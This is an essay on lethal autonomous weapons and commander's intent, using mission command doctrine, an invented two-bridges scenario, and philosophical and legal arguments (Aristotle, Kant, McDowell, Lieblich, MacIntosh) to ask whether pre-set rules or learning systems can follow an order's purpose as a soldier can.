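# Autonomous weapons, human judgement and changing orders

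## Orders, intent and what an autonomous weapon is told

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some types are decades old, such as mines and the radar-guided guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones, especially armed drones, can search an area for hours. In that time the commander's reason for ordering the attack may disappear, because the enemy has moved or someone else has already done the job. Critics argue that a machine following preset rules will attack anyway, whereas a soldier would understand what the commander wanted and stop. Defenders answer that engineers can build machines that adapt, and that soldiers also misread orders.

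### What an order contains

A military order gives a task, a purpose and limits. The task is what to do, such as holding a crossroads. The purpose is the reason for doing it, perhaps that a supply column has to pass behind the crossroads that night. The limits set the area, the end time, the means allowed and what to leave alone. The purpose starts to matter when the plan fails. While the plan is working, a unit that holds the crossroads helps the column even if nobody remembers that the column is coming.

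Commander's intent is the purpose of an operation and the result the commander wants, stated so that subordinates can act when the plan no longer fits. An article in Small Wars Journal describes the US Army's version, in which commanders personally write down an expanded purpose, the key tasks for the whole force, and the end state, meaning the condition they want at the end. The expanded purpose is deliberately wider than the "why" in the mission statement. At the crossroads, the "why" is the supply column, while the expanded purpose might be to keep the whole division moving north that week. A lieutenant who knows both can work out what to do if the column takes another road.

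Rules of engagement are different, though outsiders often confuse the two. They are a force's standing directives on when and how its members may use force, such as whether they may fire only when fired upon, or whose permission they need for a strike near a hospital. They grant or withhold permission, so a soldier can follow them and still be of no use to the commander, or even wreck the commander's plan with a series of permitted shots.

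### Mission command

Armies differ in how much they leave to subordinates. Under mission command, superiors state what they want achieved and why, and subordinates decide how. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) quotes US joint doctrine on "decentralized execution based upon mission-type orders", which emphasize purpose more than the details of the task. A 2012 US Army manual, since replaced, used the phrase "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". Disciplined initiative means departing from the plan, within set limits, to serve that intent.

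According to a passage quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, higher authorities give shorter and more general orders, and each level below adds whatever precision seems necessary. This works because someone further down can always fill in the gaps. An autonomous weapon has nobody below it, so its instructions must already contain all the precision it needs.

The idea is Prussian, and its German name is *Auftragstaktik*. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, a history published by the Australian Army's research centre, defines *Auftrag* as "purpose and objective". Its account begins in 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and put a fairly junior general, Albrecht von Roon, in charge of reorganising the army. A Cabinet Order that December warned superiors that stepping in too early kept officers from learning independence. Prince Friedrich Karl,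 a corps commander and former pupil of Roon's, recorded a story about a staff officer who calmly carried out an order. A general rebuked him for it, saying the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

Many Prussian officers disliked giving juniors this much discretion. The "normal-tacticians" wanted binding, uniform procedures because they thought the infantry attack of their day was too complicated to leave to junior officers' judgement. They lost the argument in the field manual of 1888 and again in the drill regulations of 1906, but their fear had some basis. Doctrine gave officers freedom in how they carried out their superior's intent, and by the Second World War some senior German officers were using it to pursue operations of their own choosing, which they passed off as obedience to an order "to destroy the enemy".

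Between the wars, some German officers argued that radio had reduced the need for subordinates to act independently, since they could now ask a superior. Hill and Niemi, who both have ties to the US Army War College, make a modern version of this argument. They want the decision to go to whoever understands the situation best, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far behind it. They still accept mission command as the right method for units that have lost contact with their superiors.

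### What goes into the weapon

An autonomous weapon gets its instructions as a target profile, the sensor pattern that its users have set it to treat as a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and it strikes when the readings match the profile. Users therefore choose a type of target, but not the particular vehicle or the exact time and place, which they probably will not know beforehand. In its campaign briefing *Targeting people* (2023), Stop Killer Robots borrows the ICRC's wording to say that it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike".

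The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves, weapons that lock on to a target a person has already picked, and software that only advises. Having a human set a weapon's target parameters in advance does not by itself exclude it from the category. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts, in which states discuss these weapons, included that point in its draft *Rolling text* (2025). The group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, though the title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the question of whether this was "consensus without agreement". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that US and Russian opposition kept a review conference in November from giving a mandate for a treaty.

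The December 2025 draft is also a useful guide to what people can fix before launch. Under it, states would limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks that the weapon can make on its own, and ensure that the weapon can be switched off in time or can disable or destroy itself. A planner would express these requirements as a target profile, an area, a time window and conditions for stopping. Each is a pre-assigned rule, an instruction fixed before the mission that ties an action to conditions the weapon can detect.

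The list leaves out the purpose. The planner had some reason for choosing that area and those hours, but doesn't pass it on to the weapon. The draft would also have states ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, even by learning as it operates. Diplomats understandably want this, because a weapon that changes its own task is hard to predict. But it fits poorly with mission command, under which a good subordinate changes the plan when it stops making sense.

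Military enthusiasts have long counted this constancy, which critics object to, as a selling point. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who in 2005 listed "They don't forget their orders" among the advantages of robots over soldiers.

The longer an autonomous weapon runs, the more time it has to outlast the reason for its orders. A ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles engages each one within moments, so the reason for firing, to protect the ship, hardly has time to lapse. Even if the crew leave the gun switched on for days, that reason holds for as long as the ship is there. A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Some can search for hours, and in that time a battle can change completely. The ICRC wants users to account for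 all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike, which is much harder over a whole night than over ten minutes.

It also depends on whether anyone can reach the weapon. With a radio link, a person who learns that things have changed can call off the attack. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that many of the weapons stay fixed in one place. *Warfare* says that a person's ability to monitor and react is far weaker than the machine's in systems like the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, but those systems guard a known spot against a known kind of threat. A long search without a link is more troublesome, and an enemy with a good jammer can force one on an army that didn't plan for it. US policy requires designs that let commanders and operators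 exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Without a link, they have to exercise all of that judgement before launch.

### Four kinds of change

US Army doctrine, reproduced in The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, gives everyday examples of events that disrupt plans: the enemy behaves differently than expected, a route becomes impassable, or units use up supplies at unexpected rates. For comparing soldiers with machines, it is more useful to sort these changes by how they affect the order.

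In the simplest case, a new order arrives. The commander has already noticed that the situation has changed and decided how to respond, so the recipient only has to receive the order, check that it is genuine, and switch to it. A machine with a working communications link may well do this faster than a platoon.

An overtaken order is one that is still in force after changed conditions have removed the reason for it. Suppose a patrol has orders to hold a ford until engineers finish a bridge upstream, and the engineers finish early and leave without telling anyone. Nobody has cancelled the order, and the patrol can hold the ford as easily as before, but doing so no longer achieves anything.

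An order is unworkable when nobody can carry it out as given, such as when a patrol has to cross a ford that is under two metres of floodwater. This problem is obvious enough that a fairly crude machine could detect it. Choosing what to do instead is harder, because the alternatives can only be judged against the order's purpose. A drone's usual fallback is to return home, which may be safe but do nothing to achieve that purpose.

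An order is self-defeating when its purpose still stands but carrying it out literally would defeat that purpose. For example, a gun crew has orders to shell a hill until six o'clock so that friendly infantry can take it, but the infantry reach the top at half past five. If the crew keeps firing until six, it will be shelling the soldiers it was meant to help.

Overtaken and self-defeating orders are the difficult ones for a person or machine working out of contact. The task is still possible and the conditions for acting still hold, so checking the task alone reveals no problem.

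### The test for following intent

Following intent means doing what the commander would have endorsed if they had known the facts on the spot. Hill and Niemi describe the hope behind mission command in nearly the same terms: that subordinates will act as their superiors would "if they had the same information". They doubt this because officers vary a great deal in how well they understand a situation, so officers given the same intent will do different things.

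The test depends on the facts that held at the time, so nobody fails it for not foreseeing how the battle would end. It also depends on the commander's aims, so a sergeant who thinks the operation foolish and quietly lets it fail may be wise but is not following intent. Passing the test does not make an act right, because commanders sometimes want things that the law forbids, and then the law comes first.

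A soldier or machine can also pass the test by luck, because the test covers only what they did and not how they came to do it. A munition would pass if its fuse happened to fail at the right moment. A fair comparison between soldiers and machines therefore needs a series of cases, and a way to find out what the commander would have said. Experimenters have approached this by comparing officers' actions with what their own commander intended, but after a real battle the commander may be dead or may mistakenly remember having wanted whatever turned out well.

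### Two bridges

An invented example illustrates the terms. A brigade plans to take a town at first light. The enemy's reserves are across a river, and two bridges lead from there to the town. The brigade's commander orders that no armoured vehicle may cross either bridge before dawn, so that the reserves cannot reach the town. An infantry section of about eight soldiers with anti-tank rockets covers the north bridge. A loitering munition covers the south bridge, which is so narrow that a single wreck would block it. No civilians are near either bridge.

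| | Infantry section, north bridge | Loitering munition, south bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Armoured vehicles | A target profile for armoured vehicles (size, shape, heat) |
| Area | The bridge and its approaches | A box on the map around the bridge |
| Time | Until dawn | Until dawn, when the munition disarms itself |
| Grounds for stopping early | A radio order, or the section leader's own decision within the commander's intent | A radio signal |
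| Purpose | To keep enemy reserves out of the town | No entry |

At two in the morning the radio link fails for both the soldiers and the munition. At three the enemy abandons the town, and its armoured vehicles start to leave across both bridges. No new order can get through. The old one is still in force and easy to carry out, but it is an overtaken order because the reason for it has gone. No reserves are on their way in, and the brigade is about to get the town without a fight.

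The vehicles remain lawful targets. The law of war protects fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded or sick to keep fighting, but retreating troops have not surrendered. Tanks are military objectives by nature, and the ICRC, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), sees a much lower risk that an autonomous weapon will strike a protected civilian object when its targets are of this kind. Striking the column and letting it pass would both be legal, so the example tests only intent.

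Whether the intent calls for an attack depends on the commander. Some commanders would want the column hit because those tanks will be fighting somewhere else next week. This example assumes a commander who would let the vehicles go, because the aim was to take the town. A column stuck behind a burning wreck might turn round and defend the streets after all, which would make the order self-defeating as well as out of date.

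No sensor at the bridge can detect the difference between those two commanders. A target profile can include direction of travel, so a planner who had thought of a retreat could have limited the munition to vehicles heading for the town, but the planner in this example did not think of one. The section leader at the north bridge knows the reason for the order and can see which way the vehicles are going. That is enough to work out that the order no longer serves its purpose, though a tired corporal might not do so at three in the morning.

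## The case that rules set in advance cannot follow intent

The munition at the south bridge obeys its instructions perfectly and produces a result that the commander did not want. A better planner might have prevented it. Critics of autonomous weapons claim more than this, though. They think that something similar will happen sooner or later to every weapon that works from pre-assigned rules, however good its planner. Their argument runs as follows:

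1. People write the weapon's rules before the mission, using a forecast of the conditions it will meet.
2. The commander's intent concerns an outcome, while the rules concern actions and the sensor readings that trigger them.
3. Following the rules therefore serves the intent only as long as those actions still lead to that outcome.
4. Conditions in war often depart from the forecast, and some of these departures break the connection between action and outcome.
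5. A weapon that only applies its rules cannot detect the break or make up for it.
6. So such a weapon will sometimes follow its rules and fail the commander's intent.

The planner expected any armoured vehicle crossing the south bridge before dawn to be one of the enemy's reserves entering the town. On that assumption, attacking armoured vehicles would keep the reserves out, so the planner could specify the target without the purpose. When the vehicles cross in the other direction at three, they still meet every condition the planner set, so the munition dives on the lead vehicle. The strike strands the column at the edge of the town, which was about to be empty.

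Few soldiers would dispute any of these steps, but the conclusion is modest, because "sometimes" could mean one mission in three or one in ten thousand. A defender can also reply that the planner should have written better rules. To answer that, critics have to show that nobody could write good enough rules.

### Adding more rules

Adding direction of travel to the target profile would repair the rule for a retreat, but the rule could still fail in other situations. If the enemy decided to leave and sent empty armoured carriers over the south bridge to fetch its infantry, the munition would attack the carriers because they were heading for the town, and the infantry would have to stay and fight. If enemy tanks drove out of the town to attack the brigade from the side, the commander would want to stop them, but the repaired rule would let them through.

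The number of possible situations doubles with each yes-or-no question that bears on whether to fire, such as whether the vehicle is heading for the town, whether it is carrying anyone, or whether the brigade has already arrived. Twenty such questions produce 1,048,576 situations. A planner who spent one minute on each would need 728 days without sleep. With thirty questions, there would be over a billion situations, and the work would take about two thousand years.

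These figures are a weaker objection to rules set in advance than they seem, because one rule can cover many situations. If one of the twenty questions is whether the vehicle is inside the box, "never fire outside the box" covers half of the roughly one million situations. A rule that requires particular answers to five of the questions covers 32,768. Storing an answer for every situation would also be easy. Each fire-or-hold answer takes one bit, so the full table would fit in 128 kilobytes, less than a typical photo on a phone.

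Somebody has to know the right answers in advance. A short list of rules can supply them in every situation if they depend on only one or two questions, but it will keep going wrong if the questions interact. For example, a weapon should hold fire on a column leaving the town unless the brigade wants to trap it, but even then it should hold fire if trapping the column would put the brigade's own scouts in the way. A planner who faces enough of these interactions has to go back to considering situations one at a time.

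Choosing the twenty questions also requires a forecast. The original planner never asked which way the vehicles would be going, and correct answers to any number of other questions would not have helped. However many rules there are, if two situations give the same sensor readings but the intent calls for firing in one and holding in the other, any fixed response to those readings will be wrong in one of them. This happens when one commander wants the retreating tanks destroyed and another wants them gone. The munition would need information about the commander's purpose to distinguish the two cases.

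### Holding fire when unsure

A planner who can't list every case might add a general rule to hold fire when in doubt. This is sensible when the target might be a civilian, and the law of war generally supports it. But using the rule to follow the commander's intent means guessing that the commander would mind a wrongful strike more than a missed target.

Suppose the munition has a poor view of some vehicles through smoke. Let *p* be the probability that the commander, if asked, would want them hit. Let *F* be the harm done by firing wrongly and *H* the harm done by holding wrongly. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from firing and *p* × *H* from holding, so holding is better only when *p* is below *F* / (*F* + *H*). If letting reserves into the town is nine times as bad as hitting a retreating column, the threshold is 10%, and the munition should fire at any probability above that, even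 when firing is probably a mistake. If hitting a retreating column is nine times as bad as letting reserves in, it should hold until the probability reaches 90%.

A default fixes this threshold before launch, and events can then change which mistake would do more harm. At midnight, before the assault, the reserves are the main danger. By half past three the brigade has nearly won, and the worst thing the munition can do is trap the enemy in the town. A default of flying home or self-destructing when in doubt has the same weakness, because in both cases the munition does not strike.

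The catch-all also depends on the weapon registering uncertainty, and the munition at the south bridge registers none, because its sensors measure whether the object below is an armoured vehicle, and it plainly is. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a paper for a meeting of states in Geneva, Lieblich (2016) considers the proposal that weapons should freeze in complex situations. He objects that recognising a situation as complex is already "a substantive decision that requires discretion". A planner can write a rule for recognising some kinds of complexity, but has to foresee those kinds too.

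### What philosophers thought rules leave out

Aristotle discusses this problem in law in Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He describes equity as the correction of a law where its generality makes it go wrong. Lawmakers have to speak in general terms, he writes, even about matters where no general statement is always correct, so they settle for what is usually right. When an exception arises, the judge should supply "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". The test for following a commander's intent is nearly the same. Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that builders used on the island of Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. He thought laws worked in most cases but needed a person to handle the exceptions.

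In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that to apply any rule, someone has to recognise that the case in front of them falls under it. If there is a second rule for recognising such cases, someone has to recognise when that rule applies too, and so on without end. At some point a person must see that a rule applies without relying on another rule. Kant called this ability judgement, and thought that people could sharpen it by practice but could not learn it from instructions. He wrote that a doctor, judge or statesman may know many excellent rules and still blunder in using them.

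By Kant's argument, the planner cannot avoid listing a million situations by writing one general rule, such as "attack only if the attack helps to keep the reserves out of the town", even though that rule would have given the right result in the retreat. Schieman (2022), who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, explains the problem in *LAWS and the Law* by separating very concrete rules, which anyone who understands them knows how to apply, from abstract ones such as "always treat people with respect". Computer commands are concrete, and an operating system can need around 100 million lines of them. The laws of war, however, are often abstract. One provision on fighting at sea and in the air requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, and applying it depends almost entirely on what counts as "reasonable".

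So the planner can use either concrete rules that the munition can apply but that go out of date, or an abstract rule that stays right but needs an interpreter. Schieman treats whether machines can follow abstract rules as an open question for engineers. He complains that people underestimate the difficulty because they follow such rules themselves without noticing the effort.

Kant's regress shows that applying rules must at some point rest on something other than a further rule. In people this is judgement, and in a computer it is a circuit that carries out an instruction without looking anything up. So the regress doesn't settle the matter against machines either. The circuit may apply rules badly, but showing that takes a separate argument.

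*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on Wittgenstein to make a stronger claim, that nobody can word a rule so that it can't be misinterpreted. Read literally, the brigade commander's order that no armoured vehicle may cross either bridge covers vehicles leaving the town, though the commander was thinking of vehicles arriving. Any rewording would also have more than one possible reading. On this view, choosing between readings always takes a value judgement from outside the rule.

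In the modern debate, uncodifiability is the thesis that no finite set of rules captures what good judgement would choose in every case. John McDowell defended it in his 1979 paper "Virtue and Reason", in a passage that the philosopher John Danaher quotes in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015). McDowell writes that however subtle the code, anyone who applied it mechanically would inevitably get some answers that seemed wrong. He says any unprejudiced person should find this plausible. Although this is not a proof, it is a reasonable reading of long experience with codes of conduct.

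Jonathan Dancy goes further with moral particularism, the view that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against it. For example, a tank on the south bridge is a reason to attack at midnight but a reason not to at three. If the relevance of a fact can change like this, a planner cannot give each fact a fixed weight and have the munition add them up. Other philosophers dispute Dancy's version of the view. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, for instance, raises doubts about whether it can explain how people judge some cases to be more alike than others. The tank example doesn't prove Dancy right, because someone who believes in principles can say that one principle, serving the commander's purpose, applied all night and only its consequences for tanks changed.

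### From ethics to weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to autonomous weapons on the ground that moral judgement cannot be codified. In Danaher's reconstruction, they reason that because engineers program machines with step-by-step instructions, a weapon could exercise moral judgement only if someone could reduce that judgement to an exhaustive list of principles. They hold that nobody can do this, so autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement. Just war theory, the tradition concerned with when and how to fight justly, requires those who fight to be capable of it.

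Purves and his co-authors wanted an objection that better technology could not remove, and they say that theirs holds for "future iterations of AI into perpetuity". They mostly argue that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a set of rules. Their argument doesn't require everyone to agree with McDowell or Dancy, because many philosophers who do believe in moral principles think that people need judgement to apply them. John Stuart Mill, who derived all of morality from one principle, still wrote that rules of conduct "cannot be so framed as to require no exceptions". Purves and his co-authors leave open what judgement consists of. It might take consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's views about particular cases until they fit together. They think a programmed robot could have none of these, and cite Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that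 no list of instructions can reproduce the unspoken know-how behind human decisions.

Their conclusion is about morality, a much broader subject than one commander's intent for one night. Even if morality cannot be codified, the intent for a bridge might be simple enough to write down. How much of the argument applies depends on the mission. A ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles has one purpose and hardly any exceptions, so a few rules probably capture what the captain wants. A munition that searches a contested district all night is closer to the open-ended situations McDowell had in mind.

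Danaher is unconvinced for other reasons. He finds uncodifiability plausible but isn't certain of it, and he thinks the claim about programming ignores machine learning, which lets a machine infer its own principles from sample cases. He also distrusts claims about what AI can never do, because people keep disproving them.

Danaher reports that Purves and his co-authors concede that a weapon might make fewer empirical mistakes than a soldier, such as missing a relevant fact, and fewer practical ones, such as acting too late. He illustrates this with invented figures: a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. If "wrong" means a target the commander would not have endorsed, the machine follows intent better, because only what each of them does counts. Purves and his co-authors mainly reply that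 fighters must also act for the right reasons, an argument that belongs with the case for human soldiers.

### The duty to keep deciding

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, object to autonomous weapons on grounds taken from administrative law, the law on how officials use their powers. Lieblich observes that most wars are now between a state and armed groups, often on the territory of a failing state. He thinks a powerful army acting among foreign civilians exercises something like government power over them, and so takes on some of a government's duties.

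One of those duties is to exercise discretion. In each decision, an official must consider the purpose of the law and the interests of the people affected. An official who settles every case in advance breaks this duty, which lawyers call fettering one's discretion. Lieblich defends the duty because people are owed individual consideration, and because officials who cannot adjust will make bad decisions over the long run, since nobody can foresee complicated situations well enough. He finds the same duty in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians. As he reads it, commanders and soldiers must keep exercising discretion until the last moment before pulling the trigger.

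Lieblich argues that an autonomous weapon fails this duty because nobody is exercising discretion at that last moment. Some defenders answer that the programmers exercised it earlier and built it into the weapon. Lieblich thinks this concedes his point, since the duty is to decide in real time. He also doesn't think the commander who launches the weapon can supply the missing discretion. A weapon whose actions the commander can foresee exactly is too simple to meet the law's complex standards, and the commander probably can't predict what a more sophisticated one will do. If a person can adjust the weapon significantly until the last minute, it may not be autonomous.

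Lieblich's argument is weakest where a simple weapon would satisfy the law, as when tanks are on a bridge with no civilians nearby. He accepts that if soldiers are fair targets purely because they are soldiers, attacking them takes no real discretion. But he thinks the usual moral justification for attacking them is that they pose a threat, so someone must keep some discretion even here. The tanks at three in the morning would be an awkward case for him, because they no longer threaten anyone in the town but may well threaten somebody next week.

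One of the court cases Lieblich cites is more favourable to rules than his argument is. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a British ministry had a policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25, and it turned down a company that had bought huge numbers of gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords sided with the ministry. Lord Reid said a public authority could have a policy as precise as a rule, provided it was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". By that standard, a munition with a working radio link and an attentive operator might be acceptable, but the munition at the south bridge is not, because by three o'clock there is new information and no way to communicate it.

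Lieblich also has to explain why bullets are allowed, since nobody can exercise discretion over a bullet in flight. He argues that the flight is too short for circumstances to change much. Landmines can lie in place for years, which he considers one of the things wrong with them. He adds that commanders restrict the use of mines because they know mines are unintelligent, but are tempted to stop exercising their own judgement when a weapon seems intelligent.

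Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, looks at the same delay more favourably. She writes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have treated harm from a change after launch as terrible but not immoral. She then imagines a missile that can abort on its own when a child walks into the targeted building, and says that preventing the harm "seems just". A pre-assigned rule for aborting would let that missile respond to late events better than a shell can, and so follow intent more closely, though still much less closely than a soldier who understands the order.

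Only one of Lieblich's two reasons bears on intent. It is that decisions made in advance turn out wrong in a complicated world, which restates the original argument about forecasts in legal terms. His other reason is that the people under attack are owed individual consideration, but a weapon could deny them that while doing exactly what its commander wanted.

### Who draws up the targets

Heather Roff's *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014) is about how targets are chosen before any attack. In a large headquarters, staff officers work out which enemy forces or facilities stand in the way of the commander's aims and rank them as targets. Their choices shape the rest of the campaign. For example, an army that destroys a bridge this week can't drive across it next week. Roff therefore argues that drawing up the target list is a strategic act, and that handing this task to a machine undermines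 the existing structure of command and makes the people in it redundant.

Roff's argument applies to one way of fixing the munition at the south bridge, but not to the munition as it stands, which draws up no target lists because the planner chose its type of target. A weapon that cannot revise its targets will keep following its orders after the reason for them has gone, so engineers might give the munition the commander's purpose and let it choose targets to suit. It might then crater the road on the far side as the best way to keep reserves out of the town, even though the brigade needs that road in the morning. A weapon with that much freedom is doing part of the commander's job. In a talk at Oxford, Roff said that no commander she knew of would ask for a system outside their command and control.

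Defence in Depth's *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015) predicts that autonomous systems would move smaller battlefield decisions back down to the lowest level, as mission command does, but with machines making them instead of people. Commanders would then have less control over how their intent is interpreted and carried out.

Armies already accept some of this. The section leader at the north bridge may decide to let the column go, and nobody thinks this undermines the brigade commander, because disciplined initiative has limits. An army could also limit a weapon by allowing it to drop a target but never to add one. The weapon could then let the column go but could not crater the road. That would address most of Roff's worry, but the weapon would still have to determine when dropping a target serves the purpose, and a mistake could let the reserves into the town.

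### A defence of automatic rule-following

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) argues that writing the rules well before the event, which is the critics' main complaint, is an advantage. Much of what people do as moral and legal beings, he argues, is try to hold themselves to rules, and they do it badly because they are biased, tired and weak-willed. Programmers can write rules at leisure, with colleagues checking their work and outside groups looking for bias. The machine then applies those rules under pressure without panicking.

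He gives the example of a government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons to take revenge on the other side. The government might do better to send autonomous weapons that it has programmed itself. The allies understand its intent but would depart from it, much as some German generals in the Second World War used their freedom to fight battles of their own. Autonomous weapons would follow that intent more closely because they would not take revenge.

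MacIntosh also thinks that critics ask too much of any single machine. Societies divide moral work among legislators who make laws, judges who interpret them and police who make arrests. Nobody has to master all of it, so a robot needs only enough competence for its own role. He imagines a sentencing machine that gives lighter sentences to offenders who show more remorse, which a human interviewer scores from one to ten. He suspects that people might come to accept even this crude method, because law leaves a lot of room for different reasonable answers and "good enough is all that law ever is". He even thinks a machine general may be easier to build than a machine soldier, since weighing risks and the importance of targets is simpler for a computer than recognising objects in the field.

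Many orders leave room of this kind. If a commander wants a hill watched until noon, many ways of watching it will do, and a rule that picks any of them follows the intent. The south bridge example leaves very little room, because by three o'clock the munition can only attack or hold, and the commander would accept only one of these. MacIntosh could reply that a rule which is right on 990 nights out of 1,000 is good enough, even if this night is one of the other ten. That is a fair answer to the claim that rules sometimes fail, but a critic would want to know how he arrived at 990 and what happens on the other ten nights.

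The division of labour is less reassuring when a weapon is out of contact. MacIntosh says that people lower down can resist decisions from above, much as data test a theory. Police officers, for example, can report that a law isn't working. After two o'clock, the munition at the south bridge can't send any reports, and nobody below it can correct what the planner missed.

MacIntosh concedes that following rules is not always enough. He writes that part of knowing what law is is knowing that "sometimes you should break it", and he doubts that there is always another law to say when. A robot that obeyed blindly would therefore not understand law. The Prussian general made a similar point when he told a staff officer that he should know when to disobey. As a solution, MacIntosh suggests programming machines with rules for finding better rules, or letting them learn by copying people's moral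 reflexes. Both methods go beyond rules that tie an action to conditions the weapon can detect.

### Lists and learning

The critics' argument succeeds against weapons that run on a finite list of explicit rules, for any mission long and varied enough to surprise the planner. The critics need a further premise to extend it to learning systems. Engineers show such a system many examples and adjust it until its outputs are right, so nobody has to write a rule about empty carriers. Its program is still a finite set of instructions, but they don't spell out when to fire, something McDowell thought no code could do.

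Groff and Symons (2023) argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that practical wisdom, as Aristotle describes it, works neither by following rules nor by generalising from cases. Machine learning generalises from cases, so on their account it would not produce practical wisdom however many examples it had. Even if they are right, a machine without practical wisdom might still do what the commander would have endorsed, just as someone with no ear for music can tune a guitar with an electronic tuner. Critics would also have to show that hard cases cannot be decided correctly without practical wisdom.

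*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses a thought experiment to illustrate a mathematical limit on what programs can decide. A villain who claims to have reformed delivers the software for a railway switch. A robot guard must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train towards some workmen, and release her if it could not. Although the robot can read all the code, and the code alone determines the right choice, no program can choose correctly for every possible piece of software.

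The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. If a checker could always do this correctly, an engineer could write a contrary program that takes another program's code and uses the checker to predict whether that program stops when its input is its own code. The contrary program then runs for ever if the checker predicts that the other program stops, and stops if it doesn't. When the contrary program is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is therefore wrong, so no such checker can exist.

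This result covers learning systems, because they run on ordinary computers. But it depends on having infinitely many possible programs to check, and a munition's digital sensors can produce only a finite number of readings. A table of best answers for those readings therefore always exists, like the one that fits in 128 kilobytes, even if no planner knows what to put in it. The case's inventors admit that it is artificial, and they do not claim that a human guard would do better.

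The argument looks more promising if it starts from the weaker premise that a learning system does badly in situations unlike its examples. Engineers collect those examples before the mission, so they are a forecast, just as rules are. If the premise holds for a system, the original argument applies to that system too. Even a system that has learned everything about tanks can't tell which of the two commanders it is working for unless someone gives it information about the purpose. How badly systems do in unfamiliar situations varies from one to another and can't be deduced from the nature of rules. Each system has to be tested, for example by putting it over a bridge it has never seen and sending the tanks the wrong way.

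## The case for what a human soldier adds

People who want soldiers to make these decisions usually say that soldiers have judgement. Judgement covers several abilities, and a soldier can have some without the others. Engineers might also manage to build only some of them, so it helps to look at them separately. The infantry section at the north bridge could need seven of them in one night.

### A night at the north bridge

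At the evening briefing, the section's leader can anticipate how the plan may fail and ask what to do if the radio dies, or if the enemy comes out of the town instead of going in. A short answer such as "let them go" would settle the three o'clock problem in advance. The munition couldn't ask the commander these questions, although its planner could have.

Around midnight, six lorries full of enemy infantry drive towards the bridge. The order covers only armoured vehicles, but the section leader stops the unarmoured lorries anyway because the commander wanted to keep the enemy's reserves out of the town. The commander specified "armoured" because everyone expected the reserves to come in armoured vehicles. Interpreting an order by its purpose doesn't always make a soldier gentler.

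The section leader also applies limits that nobody stated. If the section had explosives, it could stop all traffic by bringing down the bridge. The commander never ruled this out, but any competent corporal knows that the brigade will want the bridge once it holds the town.

At three o'clock, someone has to notice that events have overtaken the order. The direction of the vehicles is a clue only to a person who remembers what the order was for. Other clues are not in the order, such as soldiers riding on top of the tanks with all their baggage.

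A section leader who is still unsure can ask or delay. With the radio dead, asking means sending somebody on foot to the next unit, which could take an hour. Delaying is easier. If the section lets two vehicles pass and then sees others turning back towards the town, it can still fire on those, but it can't recall a rocket it has already fired. A planner could also write a delay into the munition's rules, but this helps only if the munition can gather new information while it waits.

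Then the section leader has to depart from the order, which takes nerve as well as intelligence. The company commander may still have wanted those tanks destroyed, and will want an explanation. A soldier who sees that an order is out of date may still carry it out, because obedience is easier to defend afterwards.

Suppose a tank breaks down on the bridge and its crew climb out with their hands up. An officer who has just arrived tells the section to shoot them. The officer's intent is clear, but the section leader has to refuse, because killing people who have surrendered is a crime. The ability to refuse an unlawful order therefore differs from the six other abilities, which help a soldier to follow a superior's intent.

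Some of this may be knowledge that soldiers cannot put into words. *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership* (Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues, 1998) suggests that a commander may find certain battlefield patterns "easier to recognize than to define concisely". If so, a planner would have trouble writing them into a target profile. The researchers gave 562 US Army officers from 44 battalions descriptions of real leadership problems, each with a set of possible responses. At platoon, company and battalion level, officers who did well on this test tended to get better ratings from their superiors, and the test predicted leadership ratings better than verbal reasoning or length of experience did. But the study dealt with leading people and deliberately left out tactics, and a good rating from a superior is only loose evidence that an officer would have let the column go.

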